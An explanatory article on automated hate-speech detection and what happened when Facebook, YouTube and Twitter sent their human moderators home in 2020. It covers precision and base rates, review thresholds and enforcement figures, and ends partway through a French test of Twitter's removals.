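# Automated Hate-Speech Detection and the Shortage of Human Moderators During the Pandemic

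## Hate speech, moderators and classifiers: the background

Hate speech is an attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The large social media platforms forbid it and use both software and human moderators to find it. The software flags posts that probably break a rule, and the moderators, who usually work for contractors, review posts and decide whether they stay up. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic closed offices, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) sent most of their moderators home and let software decide more cases on its own. Software that handles language has improved much since then, and platforms have begun to replace moderators with it by choice.

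### Where the line runs

Laws and platform rules define hate speech differently. An invented example is a post by a user in England that reads, "No Muslims allowed in our town. They're dirty."

The platform rule is Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.) It forbids "direct attacks against people" on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Attacks on ideas and institutions mostly fall outside it, so a user may call Islam false. Meta sorts the forbidden attacks into two tiers. Tier 1, the more severe, includes comparisons to vermin or germs, claims that a group are murderers or sexual predators, and slurs. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion, such as Meta's own example, "No X allowed!", and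 insults, including those about dirtiness. The invented post breaks Tier 2 twice. It would also have broken Facebook's 2020 rule. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants*, a New York University study, Barrett (2020) lists comparisons to filth among the "direct attacks" that Facebook banned at the time.

A criminal court in England and Wales would instead apply Part 3A of the *Public Order Act 1986*. Under it, a person who publishes written material commits the offence of stirring up religious hatred only if the material is threatening and the person intends to stir up that hatred. The post insults Muslims and tells them to keep out, but on its face it threatens nobody, and a prosecutor would also have to prove intent. Brown's *The Politics Behind the Introduction of Stirring Up Religious Hatred Offences* notes that a proviso in the law protects discussion, criticism and ridicule of religious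 beliefs and practices. Meta can therefore remove the post even though its author has probably not committed this offence.

Whether hate speech is illegal may also depend on the country. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, in the English translation in the University of Nottingham's *Incitement* collection, covers incitement to hatred against a religious group "in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace", which is a test of the speech's likely effect. In *Online content moderation*, the European Union's rights agency, FRA (2023), asked lawmakers for clearer rules on which online hate is illegal.

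People can disagree even when they apply the same rule to the same post. In 2024 a German Facebook page posted an image with text telling people to stop coming to Germany and saying the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta's rules protect immigrants only from Tier 1 attacks, and only when the attack targets more than half of the group. Meta left the post up because the text did not make clear whether it meant all, most or some immigrants, and its internal guidance is to leave a post up when this is unclear. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, reviewed the case in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). The majority took the absence of any word like "some" as a sign that the post meant immigrants in general, and ordered its removal. A minority did not think the post made a claim about immigrants in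 general.

Elsewhere in its rule, Meta resolves doubt the other way. A user may repeat hate speech to condemn it, but Meta may remove the post if the intention is unclear. Meta also changes the rule, so a post that was once forbidden can become permitted. In January 2025, it moved accusations of lesser crimes from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and the Oversight Board points out that users may now assert that most migrants are thieves.

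### The moderators

Barrett estimated that in the first half of 2020, about 15,000 people moderated content for Facebook and Instagram, 10,000 for YouTube and Google's other products, and 1,500 for Twitter. In about 2009, Facebook had a dozen employees moderating content, using a single page of rules. The company turned to outside firms soon afterwards because they cost less and could add or shed workers more easily. It had about 1,000 moderators by 2013 and 4,500 by 2016.

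By 2020 the overwhelming majority of Facebook's moderators worked for contractors such as Accenture, Genpact and Majorel, at more than 20 sites, with large hubs in India, Ireland and the Philippines. Facebook would not give Barrett the exact proportion. The moderators together understood more than 50 languages, but the platform supported more than 100, and moderators had to rely on the company's translation software for languages they didn't know.

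Christopher Gray, who began moderating for Facebook in Dublin in 2017 through the contractor CPL, described the routine to Barrett. Gray earned €12.98 an hour and worked through queues that each held one kind of content, including one for hate speech. He could ignore an item, delete it, or mark it as disturbing, which put a warning over it. CPL expected a decision in 30 to 60 seconds, or 600 to 800 items in a shift. Facebook says that its contractors enforce no quotas and that reviewers may take the time they need. Users and software together reported more than three million items a day on Facebook alone, and Gerrard (2020) observes in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* that moderators were already struggling to keep up with user reports before the pandemic.

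Privacy was one reason why the companies thought moderators could not simply work from home. Moderators see material about identifiable people, sometimes with account data attached, and the companies feared leaks and security breaches if moderators viewed that material on home computers. Google kept on site some of the staff who needed "the most sensitive content or account data", according to its *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*. A few days before the moderators went home, a Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (2020) that some review had to happen in the office "for safety, privacy and legal reasons".

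The material was another reason. Gray moved from pornography to a queue that included filmed executions and torture, and later sued CPL and Facebook, citing a diagnosis of a form of post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a similar claim on behalf of more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, connected this problem with home working on a press call on 18 March (transcript in Facebook, 2020). In an office the company could offer mental health support and make people take breaks. It could hardly enforce that in the homes of people it did not employ, and it first had to negotiate new arrangements with each contractor.

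These obstacles turned out to be partly temporary. On another press call on 12 May, Facebook (2020) reported that most of its contract reviewers could by then work from home, and that it was putting safeguards in place for users' privacy and reviewers' wellbeing. In March the companies had mostly lacked preparation, but for some weeks the effect was the same as if the work could not be done from home.

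### Measuring a classifier

A classifier is a program that scores how likely a post is to break a rule, say between 0 and 1. The platform chooses a threshold, and the system either removes posts that score above it or sends them to a moderator. YouTube said in March 2020 that, in normal times, machine learning detected potentially harmful content and human reviewers then assessed it.

Suppose that a classifier scores 100 posts, of which 10 are hate speech, and flags every post that scores above 0.8.

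| | Hate speech | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The four harmless posts in the top row are false positives. The two hateful posts that the classifier missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hate speech, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of all hate speech that the classifier flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The overall share of correct answers is less useful than either, since a program that never flagged anything would classify 90 of these 100 posts correctly but find no hate speech.

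Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.5 the same classifier might catch 9 of the 10 hateful posts but also flag 16 harmless ones, which raises recall to 90% and lowers precision to 36%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged posts. If a moderator reviews them, each false positive takes perhaps a minute to check. If the software removes them unchecked, each false positive is a harmless post taken down. A threshold that works well with moderators can therefore work poorly without them. Removing too many harmless posts is called over-enforcement, and leaving up too many that break the rules is called under-enforcement. Google acknowledged in March 2020 that its systems were "configured deliberately to identify content that may violate our policies", and warned that YouTube might therefore remove some videos that broke no rule.

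Prevalence is how common hate speech is, measured as a share of either posts or views. In the table, hate speech is 10% of posts, far more than on a real platform. But if each hateful post had 20 views and each harmless one 100, hate speech would make up only 200 of 9,200 views, or 2.2%. Facebook counts views, and only of what remains after moderation. Its prevalence estimates for early 2020, which Barrett reproduces, cover six kinds of harmful content but not hate speech. So when the moderators went home, the public had no regular figure for how much hate speech users were still seeing on Facebook.

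Facebook did publish a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate was 88.8% in the first quarter of 2020. Schroepfer (2021), then the company's chief technology officer, reported in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* that it rose from 24% in late 2017 to 97% in late 2020. The proactive rate does not measure recall, because it excludes hate speech that nobody finds.

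Suppose moderators check the 12 flagged posts in the table and remove the 8 hateful ones. A user then reports one of the two hateful posts that the classifier missed, and the platform removes that as well. The platform found eight of the nine removed posts itself, so its proactive rate is 89%. If a much worse classifier caught only four hateful posts and no user reported any, recall would halve to 40%, but the proactive rate would rise to 100%. Wrongful removals can also raise the proactive rate. If the software in the first case removed all 12 flagged posts without a check, and nobody restored the four harmless ones, the rate would rise from 89% to 92%.

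Precision and recall also have a weakness, because somebody must first decide which posts count as hate speech. Meta's rule makes that simple enough for the invented post about Muslims, but the answer for the German post would depend on which members of the Oversight Board labeled it.

### Software that models meaning

The simplest way to build a classifier is to give it a list of forbidden words. A list containing "dirty" and "Muslims" would catch the invented post. It would also catch the reply "My neighbour calls Muslims dirty and I'm ashamed of him". That reply is counterspeech, meaning speech that answers or condemns hate speech, and Meta allows it. The list would miss "Since they moved in, I wash my hands after touching the door", where the insult depends on who "they" are.

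Semantic NLP is natural language processing that models what a text means instead of matching its words. In May 2020, Facebook AI, Facebook's research arm, credited "a deeper semantic understanding of language" with much of its recent progress on hate speech. This understanding came from language models that, according to Fortune (2020), build a statistical picture of how the words in a post relate to those before and after them. Today's large language models, general text-generating systems that can take a written rule and a post and answer whether the post breaks the rule, are also semantic NLP.

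As evidence of the progress, Facebook cited a rise in its proactive rate from about 80% to 88.8% in one quarter. The number of posts it acted on for hate speech also grew by 3.9 million, to 9.6 million. Schroepfer told reporters that the increase came from better technology, not a surge in hate speech. He may well be right, but neither number measures how much hate speech the software still missed or how many of the 9.6 million posts were harmless. Anyone deciding whether to let the software work alone would want to know both.

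Barrett wrote that same spring that hate speech, unlike spam or nudity, still typically needed a person to judge context and nuance. That judgement involves several tasks. A moderator has to recognise attacks that contain no hateful words, and also notice when a hateful word isn't being used to attack anyone. Some posts make sense only to someone who knows the speaker, the audience and recent local events. The moderator must then apply the current version of a written rule, including its exceptions. Moderators' decisions also keep the classifiers up to date, and Zuckerberg conceded on the March call that with fewer people the training of the AI systems would degrade over time. Which of these tasks can software that models meaning take over, and how often does it get them wrong?

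## How software and moderators share the work, and why rarity makes errors costly

In the spring of 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, as Lykouris and Weng note in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). If each reviewer had checked 500 posts every day, together they would have seen fewer than four posts in a thousand. Software therefore has to choose which posts moderators see.

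### A post's route through the system

Platforms commonly use two thresholds, according to Lykouris and Weng. The software removes a post that scores above the higher threshold and leaves up a post that scores below the lower one. Moderators review whatever falls in between. Facebook used roughly this method in 2020. Two of its directors, King and Gotimer, explain in *How We Review Content* (2020) that its systems might remove a post if they calculated that it almost certainly broke a rule, and otherwise ranked it for review.

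Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.98. The invented post "No Muslims allowed in our town. They're dirty" scores 0.99, and the software removes it without human review. The reply "My neighbour calls Muslims dirty and I'm ashamed of him" scores 0.8 because it has some of the same words. A moderator reads it and leaves it up. The remark about washing one's hands after touching the door scores 0.2, so it stays up, and a moderator will see it only if a user reports it.

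*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's tool for simulating its review system, in which a user's report or a classifier's flag creates a "job". The system puts each job in a queue with others that share its language, region or suspected violation. A moderator with the right skills then decides the job or passes it to a colleague. Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs.

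Moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on reports, many of which concerned posts that were clearly harmless or not very serious. Meta now lets software settle some of these reports. Users can appeal when the platform removes their posts, and a moderator may then review the case even if software made the first decision. Meta also trains its software on every decision a reviewer makes.

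### Why most flagged posts are harmless

Hate speech makes up a small share of what people post. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label tweets from a single day in September 2022 and found that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) was the first to publish hate speech's share of views on Facebook, which was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020.

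This rarity lowers precision even if the classifier itself stays the same. Let π be the prevalence of hate speech among posts, r the classifier's recall, and f its false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless posts that it flags. Out of N posts, πN are hateful, and the classifier flags πrN of those. The other (1 − π)N posts are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)fN of them. Precision is the number of hateful flagged posts divided by the number of all flagged posts, and N cancels out:

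precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are hate speech and 9,990,000 are harmless. Its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 8,000 hateful posts and 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 8,000 out of 107,900, or 7.4%. About 93 of every 100 flagged posts are therefore harmless, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts.

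The classifier in the earlier example of 100 posts was worse. It flagged four of 90 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of 4.4%, but its precision was 67% because a tenth of the 100 posts were hate speech. On the invented platform, its precision would be 1.8%. Psychologists call ignoring prevalence the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

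Catching all 10,000 hateful posts would raise the classifier's precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, with recall still at 80%, would raise it to 44%. The same arithmetic applies to other rare events. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. The defence's precision is 8.3% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 47.4% with a rate of 0.1%.

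A platform that wanted to remove posts without review might require 90% precision. At 80% recall, the classifier could then flag no more than 889 harmless posts alongside the 8,000 hateful ones. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in roughly 11,000 harmless posts. The invented classifier's rate is 112 times as high.

Real classifiers fall well short of this on representative data. Tonneau and colleagues tested the best available classifier for each language on their tweets and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a large language model, achieved high recall only with very low precision.

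Moderators normally catch these errors. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) states that reviewers clear millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter.

Rarity also makes some published error rates sound better than they are. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The invented platform could meet that standard even if it removed 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless posts a day, so that half its removals were wrong, because 5,000 is only 0.05% of 10 million. Precision is more useful, and Meta now also publishes it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a figure of around 91% for Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026. But this is an average across enforcement of all its rules, so precision for hate speech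 could be much lower or higher.

### Too few moderators

If each moderator on the invented platform checks 500 posts in an eight-hour day, spending a little under a minute on each, 216 moderators can review the 107,900 flagged posts in a day. If they make no mistakes, the platform removes 8,000 hateful posts and no harmless ones.

If only 72 moderators were left, they could check 36,000 posts a day, and the backlog would grow by 71,900 posts every day unless something else changed. Even a much smaller shortfall would cause trouble, because reviewers who are almost fully busy have little spare time to handle a rush. In an example from Makhijani and colleagues, sending one more queue to reviewers in Texas raises the share of their time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rises from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

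The platform could remove everything the classifier flags. It could have the moderators review a random third of the flagged posts and leave the rest up. Or it could raise the threshold for flagging. If the higher threshold gives a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 5,000 hateful and 4,995 harmless posts, few enough for the moderators to check them all.

| | Posts reviewed | Hateful posts removed | Hateful posts left up | Harmless posts removed |
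|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 moderators, review everything flagged | 107,900 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 72 moderators, remove everything flagged | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 99,900 |
| 72 moderators, review a random third | 36,000 | about 2,670 | about 7,330 | 0 |
| 72 moderators, raise the threshold | 9,995 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The higher threshold finds nearly twice as much hate speech as reviewing a random third, and it needs only 20 moderators because about half of the posts they review are hateful. It still misses 3,000 hateful posts that the full staff would have removed.

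That leaves a choice between over-enforcement and under-enforcement. Removing everything takes down 3,000 more hateful posts than raising the threshold does, but also 99,900 more harmless ones, or about 33 harmless posts for each additional hateful one. It makes sense only if leaving up a hateful post is, on average, at least 33 times as bad as removing a harmless one. That is plausible for calls for violence, but less so for an insult that a dozen people will see.

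YouTube described much the same choice in August 2020 and decided to over-enforce. But a platform can choose differently for different policies. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) treats the threshold as dependent on the policy, so the software could remove suspected threats at a lower score than suspected insults.

### Which posts to check first

The higher threshold leaves 52 of the 72 moderators with nothing to do, so they could review the posts below it in order of score. Even if those scores carried no information, these moderators would find about 800 more hateful posts, for a total of 5,800. If the scores carried some information, they would find more. Once a platform ranks posts this way, the lower threshold matters less than how far down the list the moderators get.

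Classifiers are better at ranking posts than at deciding which ones are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Based on their averages, only about one in 22 tweets in this top group was hateful, far too low a share for automatic removal. But that is nearly 16 times the rate among all tweets, so the group is a good place for moderators to look.

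Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. By this measure, even a post that very likely breaks a rule can wait if nobody will see it again. Meta therefore ranks posts by how severe the potential harm is, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break a rule.

Suppose post A has a 90% chance of being hate speech and will get another 100 views, while post B has a 30% chance and will get another 5,000. Reviewing A and removing it if it is hateful prevents an expected 90 views of hate speech, compared with 1,500 for B. Moderators should review B first, especially if it may be a call for violence. Accounting for review time, as in the "review value" that Makhijani and colleagues describe, can change the order. If A takes ten seconds to read and B is a ten-minute video, a minute spent on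 posts like A prevents an expected 540 views, compared with 150 for B.

The hard part is knowing how many views a post will get. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, describe how platforms deal with this in practice. Some rank by the probability of a violation alone. Others multiply that probability by the post's recent views, which underrates a post that is about to take off. A platform can also multiply it by a forecast of the views still to come, but may then spend its moderators on posts that could go viral and mostly don't. (Gocmen and colleagues propose an algorithm that sometimes waits to see whether a post spreads.)

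Tonneau and colleagues simulated what ranking could achieve on Twitter, using interactions such as likes and replies as a stand-in for exposure. Two thirds of hateful tweets drew no interactions in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% drew 80% of the interactions. Preventing 80% of the exposure to hateful tweets would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, compared with 16.6% for reviewing 80% of those tweets. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, moderation would have prevented 24.5% of the exposure on average across six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

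The simulation probably overstates how well ranking by exposure works. It sorts tweets partly by their interactions in the first ten minutes and then measures success by those same interactions, so the ranking in effect uses advance information about which tweets will spread. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that three moderators check every tweet, which raises the cost. With one moderator per tweet, preventing 80% of the exposure would cost 2.6% of revenue instead of 7.9%.

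Ranking by views also harms some people. King and Gotimer acknowledged that Facebook's reviewers would become less likely to look at reports of less severe posts that few people were seeing. An insult under a holiday photo may get only a handful of views, but the person it attacks is likely to see it.

### Appeals, labels and measurement

A shortage of moderators also interrupts their other work, of which appeals are the most visible part. If the invented platform removed everything flagged and one in ten removals led to an appeal, 10,790 appeals would arrive each day. Reviewing them would take 22 of the 72 moderators, even if an appeal took no longer than a first review. Appeals also correct only the mistakes that users contest.

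Fewer reviews also mean fewer labels for training the classifier. The full staff produces 107,900 labels a day. With the higher threshold, the number falls to 9,995, none of them for posts that score below it. The software chooses which posts people label and then learns from those labels, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. If users invent a new code word for an ethnic group, the classifier gives posts containing it low scores, so moderators don't see them. Without labels, the scores stay low unless users report enough of the posts.

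Automatic removal creates a similar blind spot at the top of the range, where nobody checks whether the software was right. Facebook can guard against this by sending a sample of these posts to its reviewers, according to Makhijani and colleagues, but the checks take up more of the reviewers' scarce time. These blind spots harm the classifier gradually during a shortage, as the way people write moves away from the examples it was trained on.

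Finally, people measure how well the whole system works. To estimate prevalence, Facebook (2019) samples views of content and labels what was on the screen. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The estimate includes hate speech that nobody detected, that was still waiting for review, or that a reviewer wrongly left up. Facebook (2021) calls prevalence its most important metric.

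Because hate speech is rare, it also takes a lot of work to estimate how much of it users see. If 0.1% of views are of hate speech, a simple random sample of 100,000 views will contain about 100 of them. Labelling the sample would take 200 moderators a full day at 500 items each, and chance alone could still make the estimate about 20% too high or too low. A platform can sample more efficiently, but it still needs reliable labels. A platform short of moderators may therefore also struggle to measure how much hate speech it has missed because of the shortage.

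Meta's precision metric depends on human labels too. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. This care matters because changes in labelling can affect the measurements. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which had affected how they labelled the samples.

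## What happened when moderators were sent home in 2020

On 12 March 2020, some of Facebook's contract workers still had to come to the office. An Accenture employee told The Intercept that this applied to an entire team of more than 20 people. Facebook drew public criticism for this and soon changed course. On Monday 16 March, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all announced that they would rely more on software while their offices emptied, and warned of wrongful removals (Dave, 2020, *Social media giants warn of AI moderation errors as coronavirus empties offices*, Reuters).

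### From the announcements to a partial return

Facebook planned to send all its reviewers home that week, indefinitely and with pay, and expected slower responses and more mistakes. YouTube said its systems would start removing some videos before anyone had reviewed them. It would also be more cautious about promoting videos, so some unreviewed ones might not appear in search results or recommendations. Twitter (2020) said its software could lack "the context that our teams bring".

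Twitter and YouTube also made users less likely to lose their accounts because of a false positive, though software could still wrongly remove their posts. Twitter promised not to suspend any account permanently based on software alone. YouTube promised not to give creators a strike (a penalty that counts against the channel) when software removed a video without human review, unless it was highly confident that the video broke a rule.

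Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* found this candour unusual, because platforms more often presented AI to lawmakers as a cure-all. It urged the companies to collect data on this "natural experiment" and let academics study it. The experiment was not a clean one, because other things changed besides the number of moderators. People were spending more time online, and Zuckerberg spoke on Facebook's press call of 18 March of surges in the use of its services. Central Florida Public Media's *Facebook, YouTube warn of more mistakes as machines replace moderators* (2020) reported that the volume of content to review was "skyrocketing" as the platforms cracked down on false claims about the pandemic.

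The first conspicuous failure came on 17 March, when Facebook removed many harmless posts as spam, including links to well-known publications. MobileSyrup (2020) reported a tweet by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, saying that its machine learning was "going nuts with less human oversight". Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, blamed a bug in an anti-spam system and said it was unrelated to the moderators. *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam* (Paul, 2020) reports that Facebook then restored the posts. Stamos no longer worked there and may have inferred the cause from the timing. Rosen was better placed to know, but had a reason to prefer his explanation. Either way, the failure concerned spam, so it is weak evidence about hate speech.

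Facebook moved its most sensitive work, such as suicide prevention, child exploitation and terrorism, to full-time employees. Zuckerberg feared that isolation would harm people's mental health and wanted more staff than usual on suicide and self-injury. He acknowledged that this would mean less attention to content that posed less imminent physical danger. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee on 14 May, Facebook (2020) listed the content it was prioritizing for human review: live video, child safety, suicide and self-injury, terrorism, and harmful claims about COVID-19. Hate speech was not on the list, so software probably had to handle a larger share of it.

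The moderators returned gradually. According to the letter, reviewers normally made up about half of the 35,000 people who worked on safety and security. By then most of these reviewers could work from home. Adweek reported that a small number of contract reviewers went back to offices voluntarily, with temperature checks at the start of each shift. In November Facebook still described its review capacity as reduced. By then some moderators were back in offices and had signed an open letter of protest, and Michigan Public (2020) quoted a company statement that their work "cannot be carried out from home". YouTube said in August only that it was sending reviewers to the most important areas as they came back.

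The second quarter of 2020 (April to June) is therefore the best available approximation of the period of the shortage, although many of Facebook's reviewers were working again for part of it.

### YouTube removes twice as many videos

YouTube chose to over-enforce and removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, compared with 5.6 million in the first, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Software first detected 10.8 million of the 11.4 million. MyJoyOnline (2020) reports a first-quarter figure of about six million.

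YouTube accepted the most errors in violent extremism and child safety, where its removals more than tripled. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The child safety removals included dares and challenges posted innocently.

Appeals to YouTube rose from about 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second. YouTube reinstated the video in 25% of appeals in the first quarter and 50% in the second, or about 161,000 videos. It had warned in March that appeals would take longer, but later said it had assigned extra resources to review them quickly.

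Creators appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, so appeals rose in proportion to removals. But appeals succeeded more often in the second quarter. Reinstated videos made up roughly 0.7% of all removals in the first quarter and 1.4% in the second. If creators were equally ready to appeal in both quarters, the error rate among removals approximately doubled.

The error rate is much harder to estimate. YouTube wrongly removed 161,000 videos if every uncontested removal was correct, and about 5.7 million if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones. The higher figure is probably too high, because people who have broken a rule have less reason to appeal. But the lower figure is surely too low. Three quarters of the removed videos had at most ten views, and with no strike to contest, many creators may not have bothered to appeal.

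These figures are even less informative about hate speech. YouTube classed only 0.7% of the removed videos, about 80,000, as hateful or abusive, compared with 33.5% for child safety and 28.3% for spam or misleading content. The software could have become much better or worse at recognising hateful videos without noticeably changing the totals. The doubling of successful appeals might have come entirely from other categories.

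### Facebook's count more than doubles

Facebook published separate hate-speech figures for the second quarter of 2020 in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) and for the third quarter in its November report.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: posts acted on for hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
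| Facebook: proactive rate | 89% | 95% | about 95% |
| Instagram: posts acted on for hate speech | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Instagram: proactive rate | 45% | 84% | about 95% |

Based on Facebook's proactive rate, users were the first to report 11% of the posts in the first quarter and 5% in the second, or about 1.1 million posts each time. The number that Facebook found itself rose from 8.5 million to 21.4 million, which accounts for almost all of the increase.

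Rosen attributed the increase to better technology. Facebook had expanded its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved its detection in English during the first quarter, and made further changes in English, Spanish and Burmese during the second. That explanation is plausible, but Facebook was changing its software just as it lost its reviewers, so the effects of the two can't be separated. More hate speech or a lower threshold for removal would also have raised the count.

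There is some evidence that Facebook did not lower its threshold for automatic removal. In October 2021 it said that it set a high threshold because a lower one would lead it to remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. Also, if an emergency measure like YouTube's had caused the rise, the count should have fallen as reviewers returned, but it was still 22.1 million in the third quarter. However, review capacity was still reduced that quarter, and Facebook didn't say in its 2021 statement where it had set the threshold in the spring of 2020.

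Successful appeals would have given a rough idea of the number of errors, as they did for YouTube, but Facebook could not always offer appeals during the quarter. Users therefore had less chance to correct its software in the period when it acted on the most hate speech. They could still tell the company that they disagreed with a decision, and it reviewed many of these cases and restored some posts. Rosen did not say what share of the complaints were justified.

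Facebook also could not calculate the prevalence of adult nudity or of violent and graphic content for the second quarter, because it had prioritized removing harmful content over some of its measurements. It had not yet begun to publish the prevalence of hate speech, so nobody outside the company could check whether users saw more of it after the moderators were sent home.

By contrast, Facebook acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on both platforms in the second quarter, even though Zuckerberg had assigned more people to the subject in March. On Instagram, the number was 277,400 in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third. Action against child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram also fell in the second quarter, to 481,000 posts, and then recovered to 1.0 million.

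Rosen explained that Facebook relies heavily on people in these areas. Reviewers judge the material, and their decisions also help the software find identical and nearly identical copies, so one missing decision can mean many missing removals. Facebook said it still dealt with the most harmful posts in these categories, but a count of removals can't confirm or refute that. The contrast with hate speech suggests that by 2020 Facebook had automated hate speech enforcement enough for it to continue, and even grow, with fewer people, but it doesn't show how accurate that enforcement was.

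### Why 95% was not the share of hate speech caught

Facebook's proactive rate does not answer that question, though some journalists treated it as if it did. The rate is the share of the hate speech Facebook acted on that it found before a user reported it. It leaves out any hate speech Facebook missed, and thousands of people may view a post that none of them reports. Yet according to Axios' *Facebook steps up hate speech crackdown, removing 22.5 million posts in Q2* (2020), automated systems had caught "95% of all hate speech" on the company's platforms before users ever saw it.

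Facebook's own employees had estimated that its software removed a much smaller share of hate speech. The Wall Street Journal reported their estimates in October 2021 from internal documents, and Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* republished the opening of the Journal's article. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. The engineer thought that exceeding 10% to 20% in the short to medium term would be very difficult without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5%.

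These are estimates of recall that weight each post by its views and count only automatic removals. They are compatible with a very high proactive rate. If software removed 400 of 10,000 equally viewed hateful posts and user reports led to the removal of another 12, the proactive rate would be 97%, even though the software had removed only 4% of the hate speech.

The documents also describe changes that made the proactive rate look better. In about 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other adjustments that reduced the number of complaints, so fewer removals began with a user's report. This may account for part of the rise before the pandemic, but it does not explain the jump in the second quarter of 2020, when removals that began with users' reports stayed about the same and those that began with software more than doubled.

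In its reply, Facebook denied that its technology was inadequate or that it had misrepresented its progress. It agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but argued that removals were the wrong thing to focus on. When its software flags a post as possible hate speech, but with too little confidence for removal, Facebook may show the post to fewer people, send it to a reviewer, or stop recommending the group or page that published it. The company preferred to be judged on prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%.

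This reply is partly persuasive, because the leaked estimates leave out posts that moderators removed after software had flagged them, and views that Facebook prevented by showing a post to fewer people. Unless the employees estimated how many views a deleted post would have had, they may also have undercounted fast removals, since a post that software deletes immediately gets no views.

But prevalence can be low even if software removes very little hate speech. If automatic removal had prevented 5% of hateful views and 5 in every 10,000 views were still hateful, only about 5.3 in 10,000 would have been hateful without it. Facebook gave no recall estimate of its own in its reply to compare with the leaked ones.

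Neither leaked estimate covers the spring of 2020; one comes from before it and the other from after. If the two teams used comparable methods, all the automation Facebook added in between raised the share by only one to three percentage points. Automatic removal alone therefore probably dealt with no more than a small part of the hate speech on Facebook while the moderators were away. The rest depended on reduced distribution and on the reviewers who remained.

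### A test of Twitter in France

Twitter's running updates on the pandemic counted the misleading COVID-19 tweets it had removed, but not hateful tweets. The best evidence about its handling of hate speech that spring comes from three French associations: the Jewish students' union UEJF, SOS Racisme and SOS Homophobie. They published their findings on 6 May as UEJF's *La Haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020).

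The associations searched Twitter for French phrases that combined an insult with the name of a group, such as the equivalents of "dirty Jew" and "dirty Arab", and for phrases that praised Hitler. With the help of lawyers, they discarded tweets that were not hateful or not "manifestly illegal". Between 17 March and 5 May they reported 1,110 of the remaining tweets to Twitter. When they checked each one three to five days later, Twitter had removed 126 (11.4%). They also found 78 Facebook posts by hand and reported them, and Facebook removed 53 (67.9%).

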